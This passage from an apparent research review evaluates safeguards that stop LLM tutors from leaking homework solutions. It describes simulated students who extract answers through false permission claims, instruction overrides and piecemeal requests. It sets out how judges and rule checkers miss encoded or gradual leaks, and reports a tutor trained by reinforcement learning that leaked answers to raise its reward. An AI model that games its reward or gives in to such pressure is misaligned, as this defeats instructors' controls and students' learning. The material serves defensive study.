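| H2 | Pointing to a concept or slide | "Look at the slide on division." |
| H3 | A leading question about the next step | "What is `count` at the last line if the first input is 0?" |
| H4 | The approach in words | "Treat the case of no numbers separately." |
| H5 | A worked example of another problem | A program that finds the largest number |
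| H6 | Pseudo-code with the key lines blank | "If ____, print the message" |
| H7 | The full solution | All eleven lines |

Before the model writes anything, ordinary software sets a ceiling, the highest level of help allowed in that turn. It starts from the student's record of mastered course goals. The less the student has mastered, the higher the ceiling, so stronger students have to do more of the work themselves. If a question involves several goals, the ceiling depends on the one the student has mastered least. During an exam on the topic, the ceiling drops almost to zero. The instructor can raise it to allow the full solution, but not during an exam.

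This software never reads the student's message, so a student can't persuade it to raise the ceiling. A small model does read the message, but it outputs only labels from a fixed list. These labels cover the type of message (such as "genuine question" or "solution demand"), the course goals involved, and whether the message contains code. If a student tricks that model, the worst result should be a wrong label.

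The tutor then writes a draft under the ceiling. After the code detector runs, a judge checks drafts from risky turns. A turn is risky if it concerns code and the ceiling allows none, if there is an exam, or if the student seems to be trying to extract the answer. The judge receives the ceiling and other rules for the turn, the draft, and any course material the tutor retrieved. It returns "allow", "revise" or "block", with any rule the draft broke and a one-sentence reason.

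The judge isn't given the student's message either. This stops students from manipulating the judge, but it also removes information the judge may need. Without the student's question, the reply "Yes, `count` is 0 when you divide by it" looks like a leak, even if it only confirms what the student has worked out.

After a "revise" verdict, the tutor rewrites its reply once, with the violation added to its instructions, and the code detector checks the new draft. Pisan does not describe a second check by the judge, so a new draft that again gives the fix in words could apparently reach the student.

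### What went wrong during calibration

Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students. Some were honest but stuck, and others demanded the code, falsely claimed a teaching assistant's permission or tried to override the tutor's instructions. A stronger model, the auditor, checked whether each reply had stayed within its ceiling. Pisan wanted the judge to revise at most 5% of replies to honest requests, and wanted at least 95% of replies to students applying pressure to stay within the ceiling.

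| Run | Replies to honest requests revised | Replies within the ceiling | Changes since the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% real | None |
| Second | 43% | 96% | Auditor sees the tutor's sources; stricter code detector; higher minimum ceiling for students with faulty code |
| Third | 0% | 96% | Tutor cites only retrieved material; higher minimum ceiling covers any question about code |
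| Final | 0% | 100% | Low-level replies may not name the bug; general programming facts need no source |

The first compliance figure was partly wrong because the auditor hadn't received the course material that the tutor was quoting. The auditor therefore marked legitimate citations as unsupported, and these made up half of the apparent violations. Most of the real violations were fragments of code that the tutor gave to students who pressed for it.

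The revisions of honest requests had other causes. Strong students got a low ceiling even when they showed faulty code and needed help with it, so the judge correctly enforced that ceiling by rejecting useful debugging hints. Pisan raised the minimum to H4 for such students, but the revision rate stayed at 43%. The second run hadn't recorded the judge's reasons, so Pisan started recording them and ran the test again. A third of the remaining revisions happened because the small model had labelled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt, so the new minimum didn't apply. The other two-thirds came from an instruction to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, which led the tutor to invent a citation when it had retrieved nothing relevant.

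Leaks in words appeared only after these repairs, when the tutor wrote no code but named a student's exact bug. Pisan then added a rule that low-level replies may only point to an area and ask a question. This works well at H3, but H4 allows the tutor to describe the approach in words, and the boundary between the approach and the solution is less clear. For the averaging exercise, "treat the case of no numbers separately" is both the approach and most of the fix.

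The final scores rest on very little data. Each run had about two dozen turns in total. Pisan doesn't give the number of honest requests, but 43%, with causes that divide into two-thirds and one-third, would fit three revisions out of seven. If a test of $n$ independent turns finds no failures, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 35% for seven turns and 12% for 24. Showing that the judge revises fewer than 5% of replies to honest requests would take 59 such requests in a row without a revision.

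Pisan also repaired the tutor after seeing it fail on these scripts, then retested it on the same scripts. The final run therefore shows that the known failures are gone, but not how the tutor would do with new students. No person checked the auditor's scores. Pisan acknowledges that these tests can't replace real traffic and plans to compare the judge with human raters. The record of causes is probably more useful to other developers than the 100% pass rate, because a single pass rate would have hidden nearly all of them.

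### A contract for each reply

Kadir's release control gives each reply one of five disclosure contracts. Under A0, the strictest, the tutor may only ask for the learner's next step. A1 allows it to set a smaller goal, but not to supply the decisive calculation. A2 allows it to state a concept, such as "Python can't divide by zero," but not to apply it to the problem. A3 allows it to name a procedure for the learner to carry out, such as writing an `if` statement. A4 allows a worked answer, but only with permission from the instructor, an accessibility plan or the platform for that specific problem. A student's claim to have permission isn't enough.

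A rule-based checker compares each draft with the contract. It looks for the reference answer, numbers derived from it, equations, decisive operations and signs of encoded text. In the stricter of two modes, a judge then reads the draft with the conversation so far and the reference solution. If $C$ is 1 when the draft passes the rules and $V$ is 1 when it passes the judge, the student receives

$$\tilde{y}=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } C=1 \text{ and, where the judge is in use, } V=1\\ F_a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

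where $y$ is the draft and $F_a$ is a fixed message for contract $a$. There is no second draft. An error in the checker or the judge also triggers the fixed message, so a crash can't release an unchecked reply. The system logs every step, which allows a developer to see which part failed. But as Kadir points out, this guarantees only that every reply passes through the checks, not that the checks recognise every leak.

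Kadir had Gemini 3.5 write drafts for 599 tutoring prompts and applied different checks to the same drafts. Three Gemini models then rated what the student would have seen, without knowing which check had produced it. The last two rows of the table cover replies from other sources, for comparison.

| Tutor and check | Drafts replaced | Leaks flagged by at least two raters | Leaks flagged by any rater | Helpfulness (1 to 2) |
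|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no check | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, rules only | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.5, rules and judge | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict check | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Fixed A1 hints, no language model | None | 0 | 54 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt, no check | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 |

The strict check removed every leak that a majority of raters flagged. The rules alone removed nearly all of them when the system acted on violations, but only logging violations changed nothing. The judge examined the 96 drafts that passed the rules and blocked two more, which brought no reliable gain.

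### What is a check worth if it replaces nearly every reply?

The strict check replaced 581 drafts, or 97% of the total. At most 181 of those replacements removed a leak that a majority of raters had flagged, so at least 400 removed a reply that most raters considered acceptable. Even if one rater's objection counts as a leak, at least 189 replacements were unnecessary. With this check, students mostly read fixed messages instead of the language model's replies.

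If so, the check should be compared with a tutor that uses fixed messages from the start, and it does worse. Software that gave everyone an A1 hint also had no majority flags, scored slightly higher on helpfulness than the strict check, and had far fewer flags from individual raters.

Gemini 2.5, given a tutoring prompt that left out the reference solution, leaked in 3% of replies by the majority count, and raters found it almost as helpful as the unchecked Gemini 3.5. The models differed as well as the prompts, so this doesn't prove that a prompt works better than a check. But it suggests that a developer should first reduce leaks in the drafts. Replacing 3% of replies with a fixed message does students little harm, but that message has to be excellent if it replaces 97%.

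Kadir also ran a replication, with the protocol and analysis fixed in advance, on 40 new problems and 480 sequences of messages that tried to extract the answer. With both the rules and the judge in use, the number of sequences flagged as leaks by a majority fell from 42 to 8, a drop of 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 13.1). Seven of the eight were among the original 42, and the other became a leak only after the system substituted a fixed message. Six of the eight came from a single problem.

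The system used fixed messages in 336 of 800 turns (42%), and helpfulness fell by 0.19 on the two-point scale, a much better tradeoff than in the first experiment. The judge blocked 219 of those turns and the rules blocked 117, so the judge may have contributed more than before, but the replication didn't test the two separately.

### Rules that worked only on familiar cases

A check's *sensitivity* is the share of leaks it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies it lets through. Kadir tested the rule-based checker on 200 constructed replies, and it caught 40% of the leaks and passed only 20% of the acceptable replies. After Kadir revised the rules to fit those cases, both figures reached 100%. On 200 new cases, which disguised the answer by encoding it, sensitivity was 0%.

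In a later test with 240 live sequences, the rules were triggered 99 times but stopped none of the 12 leaks that a majority of raters had found. They probably did well on the 599 drafts because they blocked most of them, including most that leaked. A programming tutor would have the same difficulty, because rules that reject "check whether `count` is 0" would miss "make sure somebody typed something first".

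The judge did better. In the first set, it caught all the leaks and passed 83% of the acceptable replies. In the fresh set, it caught 83% of the leaks and passed 96% of the acceptable replies. Kadir wrote all the cases and labels, so an independent set could be harder.

### Do judges agree with people?

The three rating models in Kadir's replication gave very different leak rates for the unchecked replies. One flagged 275 of the 480 sequences (57%), another 41 (9%) and the third 16 (3%). All three flagged fewer leaks after release control, which makes the improvement more credible than any of the rates.

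Kadir then had three people rate results from 120 sequences, before and after release control. At least two of them saw a leak in 48 of the 236 results that could be scored. A majority of the models had flagged only about 5 of those 48, though they almost never flagged a result that the people accepted. By the people's count, leaks fell by about half, from 27% to 13%, whereas the models' count in the full replication had fallen by four-fifths.

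These human ratings are also an uncertain standard. Kadir added them after the main analysis, and agreement between pairs of raters ranged from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.63. People can do better on related questions. For *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students with teaching experience label replies from science and mathematics tutors as safe or unsafe for learning. After the students trained on sample cases, the kappa was 0.76. This appears to measure the students' agreement with each other, so it doesn't show how often the three models that scored the full benchmark were right.

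When people disagree, a fair test should ask whether a judge does worse than another person would. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, set aside one human rater at a time and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others. They then compute

$$\Delta=\alpha_{\text{person}}-\alpha_{\text{judge}},$$

where each $\alpha$ measures agreement with the human median, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A positive gap means that the judge does worse than a person. On ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) and code readability, the best judges from earlier studies fell below the human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

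None of these tasks involved leaks, but judging how much a hint reveals is at least as subjective as judging how readable code is. The method needs at least four raters to work well, and Kadir had only three.

High agreement can also come from the way researchers develop a judge. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, report a kappa of 0.81 between people and a judge of tutors' replies, based on only 30 examples. They had revised the judge's prompt until agreement was high. If they used the same examples for the revisions, the true agreement is probably lower. The judge is also run only on replies in which a digit search has found the final answer. This saves work on numerical problems, but it would miss a reply that explains every step and leaves out the last number. A programming exercise usually has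 no single number to search for.

### Shared blind spots

A judge may miss a leak for the same reason that the tutor wrote it. If both consider "put a condition around the last line" a gentle hint, the judge won't flag the reply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with factual answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and they were especially lenient with models from their own family.

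Hossain and colleagues also had the model that writes EduGuard's replies check them itself. The leak rate was 16.4% with this self-check, 9.8% with the separate verifier, and 13.2% with no check. The confidence intervals overlap, and neither check looks mainly for leaks, so this is only indirect evidence about judges.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much independent evidence as

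$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten small open judges had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but with a correlation of 0.56 the three counted as only 1.4.

The three judges came from different companies, so using judges from several providers doesn't solve the problem. On the same test, the average correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kadir's use of three Gemini raters may therefore have reduced independence less than one would expect.

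Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones raised the group's independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the larger group chose the better reply 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier judges from different companies (93.3%). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim didn't test leakage, but their results suggest that one accurate judge would work better for a tutor than several weak ones.

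### Missed leaks and blocked hints

Any check can catch more leaks by blocking more replies. With several judges, the simplest way is to let a minority veto a draft. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models whether feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs was valid. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the group rejected 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

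That is an easy improvement, but more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback still got through. The newest of the 14 models date from 2025, and the test was whether feedback was correct, not whether it revealed too much. A veto would have a much larger downside in Kadir's data, where at least one rater objected to 392 of the 599 unchecked replies. A veto by a single judge would therefore block about two-thirds of them.

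Hossain and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the share of unsupported claims that EduGuard allowed in a reply. At a limit of 10%, it needlessly refused or regenerated 18.6% of safe replies. At 30%, this fell to 5.4%, but the share of unsupported claims that students saw rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. They don't report how the leak rate changed. Among 110 errors they examined by hand, common ones included refusing detailed debugging help that the course rules allowed.

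The right balance also depends on how often drafts leak the solution. For example, a judge with the accuracy Kadir measured on fresh cases (83% sensitivity and 96% specificity) might check 1,000 drafts.

| Drafts that leak | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 249 | 51 | 28 |
| 50 | 41 or 42 | 8 or 9 | 38 |

With 300 leaks, about nine in ten blocked replies do give the solution away, but with 50, nearly half of the blocked replies are fine. As tutors improve, a larger share of the same judge's blocks are mistakes, so a developer who switches to a better tutor model should measure over-blocking again.

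A developer also needs sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true leak rate $p$ from the share of replies $r$ that a judge flags. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$p=\frac{r+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

If this judge flags 10% of replies, the formula gives a true leak rate of 7.6%. Kadir's rating models, compared with human raters, miss about nine leaks in ten ($s=0.104$, $c=0.989$). The denominator is then only 0.093, so an error of one percentage point in $r$ moves the estimate by almost 11 points, and no correction can make the estimate reliable. Jain and colleagues use the same relationship, with human labels for a few models, to estimate how often other models' feedback is valid. The largest error in their estimates was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto.

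A teacher could get rough values of $s$ and $c$ by having two colleagues label a few hundred replies from the course, including many without code. The labels should separate hints that point to the bug from replies that name it or give the fix.

The harm from wrongly blocking a reply depends on what the student gets instead. Pisan's judge asks for a revision, so the student waits a little longer and usually still gets a hint about their own program. When Kadir's check wrongly rejects a draft, the student gets a message that wasn't written for their program. A tutor that rewrites rejected drafts can therefore use a stricter judge than one that replaces them, as long as the judge also checks the second draft.

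## Do the remedies hold when a student keeps pressing for the answer?

The remedies hold fairly well for some models and poorly for others. When researchers trained a simulated student to keep pressing for the answer, tutors that relied on a prompt alone leaked it in 34% to 82% of conversations. When the tutor had to reason about each reply before writing it, two of the three models leaked the answer in 3% of conversations, but the third leaked it in 38%. On programming tasks, models often wrote a complete program even under mild pressure. A student can also collect a solution piece by piece over several sessions, and most checks don't account for this.

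### Students gamed tutors long before language models

Students sometimes get correct answers by exploiting the way software gives help and feedback, instead of thinking about the material. For example, a student might click through the hints without reading them because the last one contains the answer. Researchers have called this "gaming the system" since 2004, but Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of it to 1973, when students did computer exercises on teletype machines.

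Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, use mathematics software for two lessons. They saw 24% of the students gaming it at least once. The eight who gamed it most often scored 44% on a test afterwards, compared with 78% for those who were never seen gaming it.

The eight also knew less at the start. Among students who started equally low but were not seen gaming, the average was 68%. The remaining gap of 24 points is large, but with only eight frequent gamers it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Boredom probably doesn't explain the gaming, because these eight did things like chatting and staring into space about as often as the others.

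Designers had tried removing the hints that gave the answer, or making students wait between hints. Baker and colleagues warned that such changes could start an "arms race" with students and make the software worse for the majority who used it properly. Tutors built on language models have the same problem, and Kadir cites evidence that students in real courses extract answers from them.

### A simulated student that doesn't give up

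In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested LLM tutors with simulated students who tried to get the answers to 240 school mathematics problems. Each tutor's prompt contained the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. The students used six kinds of pressure, including blunt demands, emotional appeals, flattery and false claims about the situation.

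When the students sent prewritten messages, the models gave the answer in an average of 74% of conversations with false claims and 50% of those with demands. Qwen2.5-32B gave the answer only 6% of the time in response to demands, but 71% of the time in response to false claims. A developer who tests a tutor only with demands could therefore greatly overestimate how well it withholds answers.

Real students react to what the tutor writes, so the researchers also had a language model play the student. When it was only told to press for the answer, this model often cooperated and solved the problem, which ended the conversation before the tutor could leak anything. Against this student, Qwen2.5-32B leaked in only 4% of conversations. The researchers then trained the student model on conversations containing all six kinds of pressure, and the leak rate rose to 70%. A low leak rate can mean that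 the simulated student wasn't really pressing, so developers should also check how often the student solved the problem.

When Qwen2.5-32B gave the trained student the answer, it did so after about 11 turns on average, so a test of single replies would miss many of these leaks.

### Reasoning first, or checking and rewriting

Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested two defences against the trained student. In the first, the tutor had to write a plan for guiding the student before replying, much like the hidden plan in Gabelmann and colleagues' tutor. In the second, a judge read each draft, and another model call rewrote any draft that contained the answer. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer.

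| Tutor model | Prompt alone | Reasoning first | Checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Reasoning first did at least as well as checking for every model, and it needs only one model call per reply. A larger model isn't necessarily safer, since the 72-billion-parameter one leaked more than the 32-billion-parameter one in every version.

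Checking probably did badly with Qwen2.5-7B because the model often left leaks in when it rewrote drafts. The same judge appears to have selected the drafts for rewriting and scored the final replies, so it could detect any leak that counted in the results. If so, the judge caught most of the leaks in the 61%, but the small model failed to remove them. Liffiton and colleagues also had trouble finding a model that could reliably remove code. A second check after the rewriting would stop many of these replies.

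The table therefore also omits leaks the judge can't recognise, including explanations that stop just short of the final number. The researchers didn't score the quality of the hints either, so it's unclear how much these defences hinder students who want to learn.

The mastery rule in *SHAPE* is another possible defence, and Zhao and colleagues report significantly fewer leaks with it under two kinds of pressure. A student doesn't master more concepts by arguing well, so persuasion should affect this rule less than it affects a tutor that weighs each request itself.

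With a prompt alone, GPT-5 leaked the answer much less often than the smaller models. Its leak rate was 4.58%, which matches 11 of the 240 problems and puts the true rate at roughly 3% to 8%. But some of its hints gave away too much. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer lay in a narrow range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers didn't count this as a leak because GPT-5 hadn't stated the answer, though it would probably count under Kadir's broader definition. The GPT-5 test covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show how well the model would withhold solution code.

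### Hints that grow into a program

For programming, Zhao, Knežević and Käser used Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor and HumanEval as the exercise set, in which each exercise asks for a short Python function. They ran the code in the tutor's replies and counted a leak only if the code passed the exercise's official tests. This method doesn't rely on a judge's opinion, but it misses corrected fragments and solutions described in words.

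The trained student got a working program in 88% of conversations, after about three turns on average. Having the model reason before it replied lowered this to 41%. With the same defence, the model leaked the answer in 38% of the mathematics conversations, so the remaining leaks may be due more to the model's weakness than to the subject. The researchers did not repeat the programming test with Qwen2.5-32B, for which reasoning had worked far better in mathematics.

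When the student pressed less hard, programming answers did leak more often than mathematics answers. The untrained simulated student got the answer from Qwen2.5-7B in 14% of mathematics conversations and a working program in 76% of programming conversations. Having the model reason first lowered the programming figure to 24%.

Leaks often began as legitimate help, with each reply revealing a little more than the last. The tutor would first guide the student's reasoning, then give pseudo-code, then write pieces of real code, and finally combine them into a complete program. In the averaging exercise, for example, it might explain why `count` matters, outline the missing condition, show how to write it in Python, and then "put everything together".

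A hint ladder with a fixed ceiling should help when a student keeps pressing, because the ceiling doesn't rise as the conversation gets longer. If the ceiling does rise for stuck students, it should rise only after they make relevant attempts. Otherwise, students could reach the top of the ladder by asking often enough, as they did with older software.

### Models trained to tutor

Instead of relying on a prompt, developers can train a model to tutor. Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested three such models, all trained on mathematics.

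MathDial-SFT learned by imitating teachers. Macina and colleagues collected about 3,000 conversations in which 91 people with teaching experience tutored a language model playing a confused student. The teachers mostly asked guiding questions, but they gave away information more often the longer the student stayed stuck.

In *SocraticLM*, Liu, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 play a teacher, a student and a "dean" who corrected the teacher's messages before the student saw them. They then trained a smaller model, also called SocraticLM, on the resulting 35,000 conversations.

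TutorRL learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hold whole conversations with a simulated student. Each conversation received a score, and training made the behaviour in high-scoring conversations more likely. The score was

$$r=r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda(1-r_{\text{ped}}),$$

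where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is how often the student solved the problem afterwards. The value of $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if the judges found the tutoring helpful and free of leaks, and 0 if they did not. The penalty $\lambda$ sets how much their objections matter.

With no penalty, the tutor leaked the solution in 90% of conversations, presumably because giving the student the answer easily raises $r_{\text{sol}}$. With $\lambda=1.5$, it leaked in only 5%, but the student's success rate rose by 21 percentage points instead of 36. Google's LearnLM 2.0 leaked in about 1% of conversations in the same test and raised the success rate by only 4 points. These students were artificial and the researchers tested them on the problem they had just discussed, so the results don't measure lasting learning.

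Training offered little protection against the student that pressed for answers. TutorRL leaked in 83% of those conversations, compared with 82% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained from. MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM each leaked in 70%. TutorRL took a little longer to leak than Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 8.7 turns instead of 6.3.

One likely reason is that these models had learned from confused students rather than students determined to get the answer. For example, the simulated students used to train SocraticLM differed in understanding, calculation, knowledge and interest in learning. Training a tutor against a student who presses might work better, but Zhao, Knežević and Käser used such a student only for testing. They also didn't report what happens when a trained tutor reasons first or has its drafts checked.

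### A ledger of what each learner has seen

Checking each reply separately can miss a solution given in parts. Kadir's judge reads the whole conversation, but after release control, leaks still occurred in 6 of 160 multi-turn sequences, compared with 2 of 320 single messages. A judge of this kind also has no record of the earlier messages when the student starts a new conversation.

To close that gap, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, proposed a *disclosure ledger*, a record of what the tutor has shown each learner about each problem, across all sessions. The system begins by dividing the solution into steps. In one of their problems, a bus drives for 3 hours at 54 km/h and for another 2 hours at 41 km/h. Passengers pay 7 cents for each kilometre, and the student must find the total fare:

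1. 54 × 3 = 162 km
2. 41 × 2 = 82 km
3. 162 + 82 = 244 km
4. 244 × 7 = 1,708 cents

The ledger stores the set $D$ of results that the tutor has stated and the set $M$ of operations, such as multiplication, that it has demonstrated in worked solutions. From these, the system calculates which steps the learner could now derive. This is the smallest set $C$ for which

$$C=D\cup\{v : t(v)\in M \text{ and } \mathrm{parents}(v)\subseteq C\}.$$

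Here $v$ is a step, $t(v)$ is its operation, and $\mathrm{parents}(v)$ are the earlier steps whose results it uses. A step is derivable if the tutor has stated its result, or if the tutor has demonstrated its operation and the learner can get all the numbers it needs.

Before sending a reply, the system works out $C'$, the steps that would be derivable once the learner had read it. It releases the reply only if the final answer is not in $C'$ and

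$$|C'\setminus S|\le\tau\,|V\setminus S|.$$

$V$ is the set of all steps, and $S$ contains those that the learner has already shown they can do. In other words, the derivable share of the remaining steps must not exceed $\tau$, which was 0.5 in the main tests. For the bus problem, the rule works like this:

| What the tutor would have shown the learner | Derivable steps | Decision |
|---|---|---|
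| The total distance, 244 km | 3 | Release |
| How to multiply, in a worked solution | 1 and 2 | Release, exactly at the limit |
| The total distance last week and how to multiply today | All four | Withhold today's reply |
| A full solution to the same problem with other numbers | All four | Withhold |

In the third row, the learner already has 244, and today's reply would show them how to multiply it by 7. A check that starts afresh in each session would cover only that reply and release it. When the ledger blocks a reply, the learner gets a guiding question about the earliest blocked step. Steps that learners work out for themselves don't count toward the allowance, so those who make progress can get more help.

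The system checks the tutor's reply, not the wording of the student's request. A language model turns each problem and worked solution into a list of operations, so the system can recognise an assigned problem even when its numbers have been changed. After each refusal, the system accepts looser matches, so that a student can't just keep retrying until it misses a match.

### What the ledger prevented

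Muttineni and colleagues tested the ledger with two small tutor models and 60 arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of attempts after which the learner had the final answer.

| What the learner requested | Tutor model | No check | Per-session check | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solved practice problem with new numbers | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| A solved practice problem with new numbers | Phi-3.5-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
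| One step per session | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One step per session | Phi-3.5-mini | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The ledger greatly reduced leakage through practice problems, and a simulated honest learner still finished 98% of the problems. Most of the remaining leaks came from the 18% of practice problems that were not recognised. Phi-3.5-mini leaked through every practice problem when nothing stopped it, so its expected leak rate with the ledger is 0.18, which matches the observed rate. Qwen2.5-3B leaked through 58% of them, so its expected rate is $0.58\times0.18\approx0.10$, close to the observed 0.08. Recognising more of the practice problems should therefore lower the leak rate further.

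The ledger worked no better than the per-session check when learners spread their requests across sessions. These problems had only four steps, and the simpler check already stopped most such attempts. In a separate simulation with up to eight steps and twelve sessions, the ledger lowered leakage across sessions from 34% to 25%. Tightening $\tau$ to 0.25 lowered it to 14%, but a weak but honest learner then finished only 86% of the problems instead of 94%. Baker and colleagues had warned about this kind of harm to students who aren't gaming the system.

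A solved practice problem may also not count as a leak. Beginners often learn well from worked examples, and Kadir's release control permits them. The answer probably depends on how much the student has to adapt. For the averaging exercise, a finished program that stops at −1 instead of 0 would give away nearly everything, but one that finds the largest number would leave the student real work. The ledger might distinguish the two because it matches problems by the structure of their solutions, but Muttineni and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic. Code would need its own method of dividing a solution into steps, and most problems can be solved by many different programs.

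The tutors had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and both the honest and the dishonest learners followed scripts. Real students may ask in ways that the system fails to recognise, and larger tutors may leak less to begin with. The ledger also works only if the system can identify the learner, so a student who opens a second account starts with an empty record. A student who uses another chatbot, as some did in the trial by Eastwood and colleagues, avoids the ledger.
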